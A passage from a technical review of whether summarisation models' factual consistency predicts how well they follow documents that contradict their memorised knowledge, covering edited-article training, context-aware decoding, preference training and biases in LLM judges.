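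*CLIFF* (2021) introduced the contrastive method. During training, the model sees correct summaries alongside summaries with factual errors and learns to tell them apart.

The table gives the PEGASUS results for scenario 2 with Middle replacements. The QuestEval scores are for the full set of ordinary test articles, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each figure is the average of three training runs with different random seeds, and the number after ± is the standard deviation.

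| Method | XSum: QuestEval | XSum: M_CL | XSum: M_FC | CNN/DailyMail: QuestEval | CNN/DailyMail: M_CL | CNN/DailyMail: M_FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 32.94 ± 0.05 | 0.734 | 2.43 ± 0.02 | 51.44 ± 0.05 | 0.451 | 0.43 ± 0.14 |
| Data filtering | 33.49 ± 0.24 | 0.681 | 1.91 ± 0.08 | 51.86 ± 0.03 | 0.390 | 0.46 ± 0.05 |
| Decoding | 34.11 ± 0.02 | – | 2.40 ± 0.09 | 52.60 ± 0.05 | – | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
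| Contrastive training | 33.27 ± 0.02 | 0.727 | 2.30 ± 0.16 | 51.45 ± 0.03 | 0.452 | 0.50 ± 0.10 |

The decoding rows have no M_CL because the measure depends on the model's probabilities, which this method does not change.

On XSum, decoding raised QuestEval by 1.17 points, the largest gain of any method, but barely changed M_FC. Filtering raised QuestEval by half as much but cut M_FC by about a fifth. Contrastive training improved both scores slightly, though its change in M_FC was smaller than the variation between its training runs.

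Results for BART on XSum were similar, though Song and colleagues did not test the decoding method with this model. Filtering raised QuestEval from 32.94 to 33.44 and cut M_FC from 2.14 to 1.35. Contrastive training raised QuestEval nearly as much, to 33.32, but M_FC was slightly worse than with plain fine-tuning in all three replacement groups.

These results are good evidence against the narrow claim that raising a model's QuestEval score by changing the decoding can be expected to shrink its conflict gap on XSum. They are much weaker evidence for the broader claim that consistency and robustness are not strongly correlated.

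### Why filtering may help with both

XSum's references train a model to add details from memory. Nan and colleagues found that only 79% of the names in the training references occur in the corresponding article. Filtering removes the examples with missing names, so every name the model has to produce appears in the article. A model that learns to take names from the article should make up fewer names on ordinary articles, and it should also be more likely to use the new name in an edited article.

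Direct evidence supports the first effect. When Nan and colleagues trained BART on filtered instead of unfiltered XSum data, the share of names in its summaries that occurred in the article rose from 93.6% to 98.2%. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) also reports higher shares on filtered data, and gives an example of a name that did not come from the article. PEGASUS summarised an article about Americans who could not be evacuated and included "Ivan Watson", a CNN correspondent whom the article never mentions. His name had appeared in other articles about Yemen in the training set.

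The other two methods do less to make the model favour the article over its memory. In contrastive training on ordinary news, the right name is usually in both, so the model can learn to reject the wrong summary using either. Decoding can select only from continuations to which the model already assigns high probability. With an average M_CL of 0.734, the new name's average probability was at most 0.27, even if the original name's probability was always 1. If every draft contains the remembered name, the metric cannot select a summary with the new one.

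This explanation is plausible, but Song and colleagues did not isolate the mechanism, and filtering changed other things too. Their strict filter kept only 74,241 of XSum's 204,045 training pairs, and they trained the filtered PEGASUS model for 10,000 steps instead of 30,000. A model with less training may be less confident about the original names, which would lower M_CL without any improvement in reading. More copying could also be a cause, since filtering made the summaries less abstractive. But decoding made PEGASUS's XSum summaries even less abstractive and barely changed its M_FC, so more copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

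### How much four points can tell us

Song and colleagues give no correlation coefficient for their claim. The ones below are arithmetic on their published averages.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. For QuestEval and M_FC in the XSum columns of the table, it is −0.04. A clearly negative value would mean that higher consistency goes with a smaller gap, but this value is close to zero, so the two scores appear unrelated.

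Ranking the methods gives a different impression. In the next table, 1 is the best method on each measure.

| Method | Rank on QuestEval | Rank on M_FC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Data filtering | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrastive training | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation is calculated from the squared differences. With *n* methods,

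ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (4 × 15) = 0.4.

By this measure, methods that do better on consistency also tend to do better under conflict. But nine of the 24 possible orderings of four methods give a rank correlation of 0.4 or higher, and even perfect agreement would occur by chance once in 24 times. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval around the Pearson figure gives a range from about −0.96 to 0.96, which covers nearly every possible correlation. That formula also assumes a random sample of methods, and these four are a baseline and three deliberate modifications of it.

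Small changes in the data could change the result. Plain fine-tuning and decoding differ by only 0.03 on M_FC, and if they swapped places, the rank correlation would fall to −0.2. If decoding and contrastive training swapped places instead, it would rise to 0.8, and those two differ by 0.10, well within the variation between runs. The Pearson correlation depends heavily on decoding and is −0.92 without it.

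The choice of edited articles matters as well. Here are the Pearson correlations for all the PEGASUS evaluation sets:

| Evaluation set | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1, Top | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Scenario 1, Middle | −0.59 | −0.35 |
| Scenario 1, Bottom | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| Scenario 2, Top | −0.14 | 0.34 |
| Scenario 2, Middle | −0.04 | −0.88 |
| Scenario 2, Bottom | −0.21 | 0.62 |

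On CNN/DailyMail, the relationship is strong in the Middle group and fairly strong in the opposite direction in the Bottom group. The gaps there are about half a point, and the standard deviations are often 0.1 or more, so most of this is probably noise. All six XSum values are negative, which might suggest a weak link, but they are not independent because they use the same four QuestEval scores and the same trained models.

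### A strong correlation that comes from the datasets

The correlation between QuestEval and M_FC is −0.99 across all eight points in the main results table. This figure pools two datasets with four points each, so it may overstate the evidence that consistency predicts robustness.

The combined correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two datasets. The XSum points all lie near a QuestEval score of 33 and a gap of 2.3, while the CNN/DailyMail points lie near 52 and 0.4. A line through two tight clusters that far apart will fit well however the methods compare within each dataset. If we reassigned the gaps at random among the four methods within each dataset, the combined correlation would still be between −0.98 and −0.99. If we instead subtract each dataset's average, so that only differences between methods remain, the correlation weakens to −0.24.

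The distance between the clusters has little to do with the methods. Models trained on CNN/DailyMail copy more, which helps on both ordinary and edited articles. CNN/DailyMail summaries are also longer, so one wrong name affects a smaller share of QuestEval's questions and produces a smaller gap. Summary length cannot explain the whole difference, because M_CL concerns a single word and is also lower on CNN/DailyMail, at 0.451 compared with 0.734.

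The same mistake is easy to make with any collection of published results. If most of the high consistency scores come from one dataset and most of the low ones from another, a correlation across all of them mainly reflects differences between the datasets.

### What one changed name leaves behind

In one XSum article, Turkish police arrested a Canadian woman, Ece Heper, over Facebook posts critical of the president. The program replaced "Turkey" with "Portballintrae", a village in Northern Ireland. The edited article refers to Portballintrae's penal code, but it still places the arrest in the town of Kars and names Recep Tayyip Erdogan as president.

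All four BART summarisers wrote "Turkey". Plain fine-tuning and filtering produced identical sentences about a woman charged with insulting "the president of Turkey". The decoding method's summary mentioned both places, describing an arrest in Turkey for insulting the president of "the Portballintrae province". Only the model that Song and colleagues trained on edited articles put the arrest in Portballintrae.

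Under the strict definition of factual consistency, the four summaries are unfaithful, but it is less clear whether they show memory overriding the document. The article mentions Kars and Erdogan, which both point to Turkey, and Song and colleagues attribute the error to these clues. The edit made the document inconsistent, and the summaries followed the part that matched the models' prior knowledge.

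Xie et al. (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that language models readily accept evidence that contradicts their memory if it is coherent and convincing. When some of the evidence supports their memory and some contradicts it, they tend to favour the part that agrees. An article with one altered name is closer to this mixed case than a real report of a change of government would be, because the real report's other details would fit the new facts. Single-name edits may therefore exaggerate how often a summariser would fail on a coherent article.

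A second example shows errors that do not restore the original name. After "Cherry Island" replaced "London" in an article about the sale of a shopping centre in Barking, the summaries from two baseline models and the filtered model placed the shopping centre in Londonderry. The decoding method's summary mentioned the former owner of one of Northern Ireland's largest shopping centres. The article mentions a Northern Irish loan book, which probably suggested these locations. A test that only checked whether "London" reappeared would miss all four errors, while M_FC can at least register them.

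### Unfamiliar names

A model may also have trouble with a new name because the name is rare. "Portballintrae" would be improbable in almost any summary, whether or not it contradicted anything. A low probability for the new name raises M_CL, so part of the measured drop may come from the name's rarity.

*MemoReason* (2026) separates these two effects for current models on a different task, reasoning over documents. Accuracy fell as the share of names replaced with invented ones rose from zero to half, then partly recovered as more were replaced. It was still lower on documents with only invented names than on the originals. When every name is replaced, little in the document can conflict with what the model has memorised, so the remaining loss reflects unfamiliarity. The extra loss around the halfway point occurs when familiar and altered names appear together, as they do in the articles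 of Song and colleagues.

Song and colleagues ran a partial check by testing each model on articles selected with the other model's knowledge. If only general features such as word frequency mattered, it should make no difference which model was used for the selection. But with Bottom replacements, M_CL was always lower on the articles selected for the other model. It fell only from 0.744 to 0.725 for PEGASUS on XSum, and from 0.419 to 0.327 for BART on CNN/DailyMail, so M_CL kept most of its value in every case. This could be because two models trained on similar text share much of their knowledge, or because rare names are hard for any model.

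### One larger model

Song and colleagues also tested one large language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT. They used the PEGASUS evaluation sets, so the edits contradict PEGASUS's predictions but may not always contradict what gpt-3.5-turbo had learned. On XSum, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 43.54 on QuestEval, ten points above plain PEGASUS, with an M_FC of 1.48. On CNN/DailyMail, it did worse than plain PEGASUS on both measures, with a QuestEval score of 47.71 and an M_FC of 0.85.

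They read these results as a sign that factual adaptiveness improves with size, but this holds only for XSum. Adding the fifth model changes the correlation for scenario 2 with Middle replacements, calculated as before, from −0.04 to −0.86 on XSum and from −0.88 to −0.98 on CNN/DailyMail. A single distant point causes both changes, so they aren't evidence of a general rule, but they do show how much the answer depends on the choice of models. The four versions of PEGASUS differ by about a point on QuestEval, and other influences can easily hide a relationship over such a narrow range.

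### The closest earlier and later studies

*FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), an older study of more varied systems, found the opposite. It gave each of five summarisers an article and the beginning of its reference summary, cut off just before a name or number. It then tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to any other name or number from the article than to the correct one. A model was robust if this seldom happened. The study compared these failure rates with the share of each system's summaries that human annotators had judged incorrect.

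| System | XSum: failures | XSum: incorrect summaries | CNN/DailyMail: failures | CNN/DailyMail: incorrect summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransS2S | 53.1% | 96.9% | 48.0% | 74.8% |
| BERTSum | 40.1% | 83.7% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
| T5 | 37.3% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 26.7% |
| BART | 26.7% | 66.7% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| PEGASUS | 22.4% | 60.7% | 28.3% | 13.3% |

Wu and colleagues reported a Pearson correlation of 0.57 and a rank correlation of 0.60 for the two datasets combined. Within XSum the two rankings are identical, and within CNN/DailyMail their correlation is 0.9. Combining the datasets lowers the correlation because XSum summaries contain far more errors at any given failure rate.

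Wu and colleagues reached a different outcome from Song and colleagues, but they used a different test. They did not edit the articles, and the wrong answers came from the article itself, so the test shows whether a model confuses two things it has just read. The article does not have to contradict the model's memory. The five systems range from a model with no pre-training to the strongest summarisers of the time, and a better model is likely to do better on both measures. The human judgements came from three separate annotation efforts, which may not have used the same standard.

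More recent work on edited documents has the opposite gap. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked GPT and Llama models to summarise them, but did not score the same models' consistency on the unaltered texts. Larger models generally put the true name back more often. With one of the editing methods, GPT-4o did so in just over 5% of cases and GPT-4o-mini about half as often. Without consistency scores, we cannot tell whether the models that restored more names would also have scored higher on consistency.

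## Interventions: does improving one property improve the other?

Language models differ in many ways, so a correlation between their scores on the two properties may come from something else, such as their size or training data. An intervention starts from a single model, changes how it learns or how it chooses words, and compares both properties before and after. If one score changes a lot and the other does not, then developers can change one property without changing the other, which a correlation cannot establish. If both scores improve, the result is harder to interpret, because one part of a training method may help with ordinary documents while another part helps with conflicts.

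The decoding method that Song and colleagues tested in their comparison raised the QuestEval score on XSum but left the conflict gap almost unchanged, so improving factual consistency did little to improve conflict handling. They then tried to narrow the gap directly.

### Training on edited articles

Song and colleagues' method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds edited articles to the training data. They ran the program that had produced their test articles on the training sets, using Middle replacements and the scenario 2 check with the same threshold as before. The program edits the reference summary along with the article, so each new summary agrees with its new article. They then added a random sample of these pairs to the original training set, equal to 10% of its size, or about 20,400 pairs for XSum.

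They combined this with contrastive training, which needs correct and incorrect summaries of each article, and made the same replacement in those summaries. If an article had no incorrect summary, they created one by putting a different wrong name into the reference. During training, the model therefore has to produce names that its earlier training made improbable and that it can get only from the article.

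The table compares contrastive training alone (before the arrow) with contrastive training plus edited articles (after it). FactPEGASUS is a version of PEGASUS with pre-training aimed at factual consistency. M_CL is the drop in the correct name's probability, and M_FC is the drop in QuestEval. Lower is better for both.

| Model and dataset | QuestEval | M_CL | M_FC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, XSum | 33.27 → 33.26 | 0.727 → 0.132 | 2.30 → 1.20 |
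| BART, XSum | 33.32 → 33.39 | 0.742 → 0.113 | 2.19 → 1.20 |
| FactPEGASUS, XSum | 34.02 → 34.12 | 0.597 → 0.149 | 1.59 → 1.16 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | 51.45 → 51.37 | 0.452 → 0.096 | 0.50 → 0.41 |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 51.07 → 51.01 | 0.435 → 0.074 | 0.52 → 0.56 |

On XSum, the conflict gap of PEGASUS and BART fell by almost half, while their QuestEval scores on ordinary articles changed by less than 0.1. More copying does not explain the smaller gap, because PEGASUS's abstractiveness score on XSum only fell from 78.5 to 78.3, on a measure that ranges from about 10 to 80 across these models.

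The exception is BART on CNN/DailyMail, where M_FC rose slightly. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.21, so this is best read as no change. The gap was only half a point to begin with, which left little room to reduce it. Even there, the augmented model used the new name without the old one much more often than the other methods did.

The two measures clearly separate here, partly because QuestEval on ordinary articles could hardly have changed. If 2% of XSum's test articles conflict with what PEGASUS learned, cutting the gap by 1.10 points raises the average by 0.02, and even at 10% the increase would be only 0.11. The result therefore shows that the benchmark score can miss a large improvement in conflict handling, but not that reading ordinary articles and reading false ones are unrelated skills.

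### Training on the test's own kind of edit

The same program made the training and test edits, using the same threshold and group of replacements. A model could do well just by learning to copy an unexpected name whenever the summary needs a name. That would not help with a changed date or quantity, which the program never edited, or with an article that reports a different outcome in different words.

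Song and colleagues checked part of this by training BART on one group of replacements and testing it on all three. The table shows M_CL on XSum when the number of edited articles equals 10% of the training set.

| Group in training | Top test | Middle test | Bottom test | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edited articles | 0.748 | 0.742 | 0.747 | 33.32 |
| Top | 0.147 | 0.188 | 0.236 | 33.37 |
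| Middle | 0.163 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 33.39 |
| Bottom | 0.285 | 0.159 | 0.081 | 33.37 |

Each test group has its lowest value when the training edits came from the same group, so some of the gain depends on the match. But even the worst mismatch gives 0.285, far below the 0.748 of the model without edited articles. Halving the edited articles to 5% raised every M_CL value by about 0.04 or 0.05, again with almost no effect on QuestEval.

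The two measures also improved by different amounts for PEGASUS on XSum, where M_CL fell by 82% and M_FC by 48%. M_FC is the better guide to what a user would notice because it depends on the summaries the model writes, while M_CL is close to what the training directly optimises.

Another reason for caution is that training on counterfactual text does not automatically teach a model to accept it. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 worked examples of reasoning from a hypothetical premise. In a typical question, the premise was that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the model had to say whether such rain promotes the growth of cacti. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 90% when the premise added new information, but accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing when the premise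 contradicted the model's existing knowledge. This evidence is limited because 160 examples is a small number and the questions require the model to combine the premise with its own knowledge, which a summariser does not need to do.

### Comparing the model with and without the document

Context-aware decoding, the method in *Trusting Your Evidence*, leaves the model's weights alone. At each step it runs the model twice, once with the document and once with only the instruction and the words written so far. It then combines the two sets of probabilities:

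P_CAD(w) ∝ P(w | with document) × [P(w | with document) / P(w | without document)]^α

The sign ∝ means the products still need rescaling to add up to 1. The ratio in brackets is above 1 for words the document makes more likely and below 1 for those it makes less likely. α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

In the paper's example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers "Two" when asked how many times the country has won. The invented probabilities below cover this document and an older one that lists only the first two wins and so agrees with the model's memory. For simplicity, "other words" counts as a single word.

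| Next word | No document | New article | New article, α = 1 | Old article | Old article, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| "Three" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| "1986" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Other words | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With the new article, "Three" gets 0.40 × (0.40 / 0.10) = 1.6 and "Two" gets 0.50 × (0.50 / 0.80) = 0.31, so the correct answer, "Three", wins easily. With the old article, the adjustment turns a right answer into a wrong one. The article mentions 1986, which makes that word twelve times as likely as before, and the formula raises its score because of the increase, even though "1986" does not answer the question. At α = 0.5, the correct word would win in both cases, with a probability of just over 0.6.

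*Trusting Your Evidence* used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for conflict tasks. In the next table, FactKB is a consistency metric, NQ-Swap contains questions about passages with a substituted answer, and MemoTrap contains the proverbs with unusual endings. The last row gives accuracy on Natural Questions with unaltered passages.

| Test | LLaMA-30B | FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
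| XSum, FactKB | 47.7 → 66.4 | 29.8 → 35.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail, FactKB | 76.8 → 87.8 | 90.4 → 93.1 |
| NQ-Swap | 9.6 → 37.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 |
| MemoTrap | 25.8 → 50.6 | 82.0 → 88.7 |
| Natural Questions | 23.8 → 34.0 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

All eight models in the study improved on both summarisation datasets and both conflict tests. Models that gained more on XSum also tended to gain more on NQ-Swap. The correlation between the two gains, calculated from the published scores, is 0.85, or 0.60 without the two FLAN-T5 models.

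The same eight models show how misleading a comparison without an intervention can be. Before the change in decoding, accuracy on NQ-Swap had a correlation of −0.81 with consistency on XSum but 0.81 with consistency on CNN/DailyMail. Both figures are mostly due to the two FLAN-T5 models. Their earlier training included Natural Questions, so they did far better than the others on NQ-Swap, and they happened to rank last on XSum and first on CNN/DailyMail.

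However, some of the summarisation gain from context-aware decoding may come from less randomness rather than greater reliance on the source text. The baseline always chose the most probable word in the conflict tasks (greedy decoding), but for summaries it chose at random among the more probable words. Context-aware decoding tends to concentrate probability on fewer words, which makes that choice less random.

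*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) used greedy decoding for both kinds of task. With Llama-3-70B, context-aware decoding raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 55.7% to 81.3%, while AlignScore fell slightly, from 85.3 to 84.3 on XSum and from 91.4 to 91.0 on CNN/DailyMail. The method still helped under conflict but no longer helped with ordinary news summaries. The model and metric were also different, so the baseline is only one possible explanation.

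The method still improved some summaries. On TofuEval, a newer test of topic-focused conversation summaries, AlignScore rose from 76.7 to 83.9. Wang and colleagues found several CNN/DailyMail articles in a collection widely used to train language models, and suggest a lack of knowledge conflict may limit how much such methods help on the older datasets.

### Harm when there is no conflict

To test the method without any conflict, Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B 500 questions from Natural Questions. They then replaced the correct answer in each passage with the model's own, so the passage always agreed with the model, even when the model was wrong. The last column below is accuracy on these agreeing passages minus accuracy on contradicting ones, which is the question-answering equivalent of a conflict gap.

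| Decoding | Passage agrees | Passage contradicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 88.2% | 51.6% | 36.6 |
| Context-aware | 64.0% | 79.6% | −15.6 |
| AdaCAD | 86.4% | 62.8% | 23.6 |

Context-aware decoding reversed the gap, so that the model became better at reading passages that contradicted its knowledge than passages that agreed with it. Part of the change came from worse performance on the passages that agreed, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. The method could also make answers irrelevant. When asked how many steps the CN Tower has, the model produced a sentence about a police officer who climbed the stairs in 7 minutes and 52 seconds.

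AdaCAD, their alternative, recalculates α for every word. It sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities with and without the document, which is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no words in common. In the World Cup example, the old article gives a divergence of about 0.06, and "Two" keeps a probability of 0.79. The new article gives about 0.09, which is too small to correct the mistake, so "Two" stays ahead of "Three" by 0.46 to 0.44. In the real results, AdaCAD also does less harm than context-aware decoding when there is no conflict and improves answers less when there is one.

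For summaries, Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3 because the divergence tends to be low in the opening words. With this minimum, AdaCAD raised AlignScore from 91.4 to 95.0 on CNN/DailyMail, but only from 85.3 to 85.8 on XSum. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) mainly aims to avoid such side effects.

### Training models to follow the text they are given

Other researchers change the model itself. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built ConFiQA, a set of questions based on facts in the Wikidata database. GPT-4 wrote a passage about each fact, and the researchers replaced the key name. In one example, the passages make the English footballer Bobby Moore an American and Željko Komšić the US head of state. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country. A faithful answer is Komšić, and a "stubborn" one is Charles III.

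Bi and colleagues trained models on pairs of such answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β × [log(P_new(faithful) / P_old(faithful)) − log(P_new(stubborn) / P_old(stubborn))]).

P_old is a probability from the original model, and P_new is a probability from the model being trained. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the new model may drift from the original. The quantity falls when the faithful answer gains probability relative to the stubborn one.

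On single-fact questions, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that followed the passage rose from 35.8% to 69.7%. Training the model to imitate the faithful answers, without showing it the stubborn ones, raised the share to only 36.9%. Bi and colleagues tested their models on questions and editing instructions but not on summaries.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, filled that gap by rerunning Context-DPO and scoring the results on XSum, alongside their own method, CANOE. CANOE uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. It trains on 10,000 short questions about passages written by GPT-4o, and half of the passages contain something false.

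For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer, then a short one. It earns one point for following the format, one if the short answer is exactly right, and one if it can recover the right short answer from its long answer without the passage. This third point encourages full sentences that preserve the passage's facts. When Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers, the model learned to copy fragments, and its entire summary of an article about the revival of a struggling comedy club was "Comedy clubs".

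They compared CANOE with two other methods. The first trains the model to imitate the correct answers to the same 10,000 questions. The second, SCOPE, is a form of preference training. They applied it to 10,000 XSum articles, so it targets only ordinary summaries.

### The gains side by side

The table shows how each intervention changed scores on ordinary XSum articles and on conflict tests. In the rows from Si and colleagues, XSum consistency is the percentage of 1,000 summaries in which the MiniCheck model detected no unsupported statement. Accuracy on ConFiQA is the percentage of responses that contain the passage's answer.

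| Intervention | Model | Ordinary XSum articles | Conflict test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited training articles | PEGASUS | −0.01 (QuestEval) | gap smaller by 1.10 (M_FC) | Separation |
| Context-aware decoding, random baseline for summaries | LLaMA-30B | +18.7 (FactKB) | +28.1 (NQ-Swap) | Both improve |
| Context-aware decoding, greedy | Llama-3-70B | −0.9 (AlignScore) | +25.6 (NQ-Swap) | Separation |
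| AdaCAD | Llama-3-70B | +0.5 (AlignScore) | +14.3 (NQ-Swap) | Separation |
| Imitating correct answers | Llama-3-8B | −2.0 | +12.1 (ConFiQA) | Separation |
| Imitating correct answers | Qwen-2.5-7B | −8.2 | +8.8 (ConFiQA) | Separation |
| Context-DPO | Llama-3-8B | +1.0 | +14.7 (ConFiQA) | Separation |
| Context-DPO | Qwen-2.5-7B | −3.2 | +9.6 (ConFiQA) | Separation |
| SCOPE | Llama-3-8B | +6.1 | +6.4 (ConFiQA) | Both improve |
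| SCOPE | Qwen-2.5-7B | +4.9 | −13.1 (ConFiQA) | Separation |
| CANOE | Llama-3-8B | +10.2 | +22.7 (ConFiQA) | Both improve |
| CANOE | Qwen-2.5-7B | +9.0 | +14.2 (ConFiQA) | Both improve |
| CANOE | Qwen-2.5-14B | +7.5 | +40.1 (ConFiQA) | Both improve |

The studies use different units, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size. A change of one or two points on 1,000 summaries could be chance. Only the first row measures conflict handling in summaries. The other rows measure it with short questions, so some of the difference between the effects on consistency and on conflict handling may come from the change of task.

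The SCOPE rows are the closest to what a developer does to raise a benchmark score. The training used only ordinary articles and made both models more consistent on XSum. Llama then did better on ConFiQA, and Qwen did much worse. The same split appeared on two other tests with false passages. On altered Natural Questions passages, Llama gained 15.4 points and Qwen lost 12.9. On the multiple-choice test FaithEval, Llama gained 3.7 and Qwen lost 3.8. A rise in consistency therefore did not predict whether a model would do better or worse under conflict.

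The result depends on how Si and colleagues count correct answers. When they count only exact matches, Llama's ConFiQA score falls from 49.2% to 35.7% after SCOPE training. But exact matching penalises a model for answering in a full sentence. On the same questions with true passages, the original Llama model's answers matched exactly only 11.4% of the time but included the right answer 59.3% of the time.

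CANOE provides the best evidence of transfer, since training on short questions also improved summaries. The false passages in the training data seem to have contributed. When Si and colleagues replaced them with true ones, average consistency on summarising, simplifying and long-form answering fell from 74.6% to 69.7%, compared with 66.6% for the original Llama model. But replacing the 1,000 examples that mix several passages lowered the average by almost as much, 4.4 points. The benefit may come from harder reading exercises in general rather than from contradiction in particular.

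Better accuracy under conflict did not always mean a smaller gap between true and false passages. ConFiQA's questions come with both kinds of passage, so this gap can be calculated for each model. CANOE raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 68.4% to 83.5% on true passages and from 61.0% to 75.2% on false ones, so its gap grew from 7.4 to 8.3 points. Llama also improved on both kinds of passage, and its gap grew from 1.1 to 4.0 points. The gap shrank only for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-14B, from 14.1 to 1.1 points.

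The kind of edit matters for these methods too, because training a model to accept one kind of false statement can make it worse at accepting another. Context-DPO was trained on ConFiQA itself, and CANOE's training questions use the same 41 types of fact as ConFiQA. FaithEval is a more independent test because it uses science questions with false passages. Despite its gains on ConFiQA, Context-DPO lowered accuracy on FaithEval from 52.0% to 37.5% for Llama and from 56.1% to 45.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B. CANOE raised accuracy by 22.6 points for Llama and 14.4 points for Qwen.

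## Whether automatic judges can score summaries of false documents

Most conflict tests in the intervention studies used short questions, whose answers a program can mark by looking for the expected name. A summary can word a false claim in many ways, so researchers usually score summaries with a consistency metric or an LLM judge. These scorers are built on language models and have parametric knowledge of their own. When a document contradicts that knowledge, the scorer may mark down a summary that reports the document correctly, or pass one that corrects the false claim without saying so.

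### How a biased judge changes the conflict gap

Suppose an edited article states that the 2012 Olympic Games took place in Madrid. A judge can make two mistakes, with opposite effects on the conflict gap:

| | Judge passes the summary | Judge fails the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary says Madrid, like the article | Correct verdict | Gap looks too large |
| Summary silently restores London | Gap looks too small | Correct verdict |

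As a hypothetical example, suppose a summariser is faithful to 95 of 100 ordinary articles and 80 of 100 edited ones, and its summaries of the other 20 edited articles restore the original fact. The true gap is 15 percentage points. The next table shows what four judges would report if they made no mistakes on the ordinary articles.

| Faithful summaries failed | Corrected summaries passed | Measured consistency on edited articles | Measured gap |
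|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 15 |
| 20 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 60% | 35 |
| 0 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 90% | 5 |
| 10 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 15 |

The last judge gets the gap right although 20 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. In general, if *r* is the share of faithful summaries that a judge fails and *s* the share of unfaithful ones that it passes, then

measured C = C × (1 − r) + (1 − C) × s.

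When a judge's error rates, *r* and *s*, are the same for articles that agree with its knowledge and articles that contradict it, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − r − s). These errors therefore make the gap look smaller. A judge can produce a gap where none exists only if its error rates differ between the two kinds of article.

### Grading answers against a swapped reference

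The largest test of this kind of bias used question answering. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen LLM judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. They took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ and 452 from FreshQA, then replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell, an American actor.

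GPT-4o wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference, which gives four pairings per question. A judge should accept an answer that matches the reference it receives and reject one that does not, whether or not the reference is true. Lee and colleagues averaged each judge's accuracy over the two candidate answers and calculated

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references.

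They call this the reference-polarity accuracy gap. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacements were random answers of the same type. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

GPT-4o's errors were mostly of one kind, which suggests it was not guessing, despite an accuracy near 50%. The table separates the two kinds of error for six of the judges on SciQ with random replacements. The last two columns correspond to *r* and *s* in the formula above.

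| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Rejects answers that match the swapped reference | Accepts original answers that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 69.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 7.3% | 76.0% |
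| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o seldom accepted the original answer against a swapped reference, but it rejected most answers that matched the swapped reference. Qwen-3-4B-think, a small model that reasons before it answers, did nearly the reverse. If these judges made the same errors on the 80 faithful and 20 corrected summaries in the invented example, the measured consistency would be 14% with GPT-4o, 89% with Qwen-3-4B-think and 81% with GPT-5. A study could therefore find a very large conflict gap or almost none, depending on which judge it used.

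### What makes the bias larger or smaller

Random replacements are often absurd. When GPT-5 wrote plausible wrong answers instead, the accuracy gap on SciQ fell from 48.7 to 22.0 points for GPT-4o and from 59.8 to 13.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. Lee and colleagues suggest that a random replacement conflicts more strongly with the judge's knowledge. Even a judge that had never learned about Shere Khan might also reject "Bing Russell", because an actor makes no sense as the enemy of a story character.

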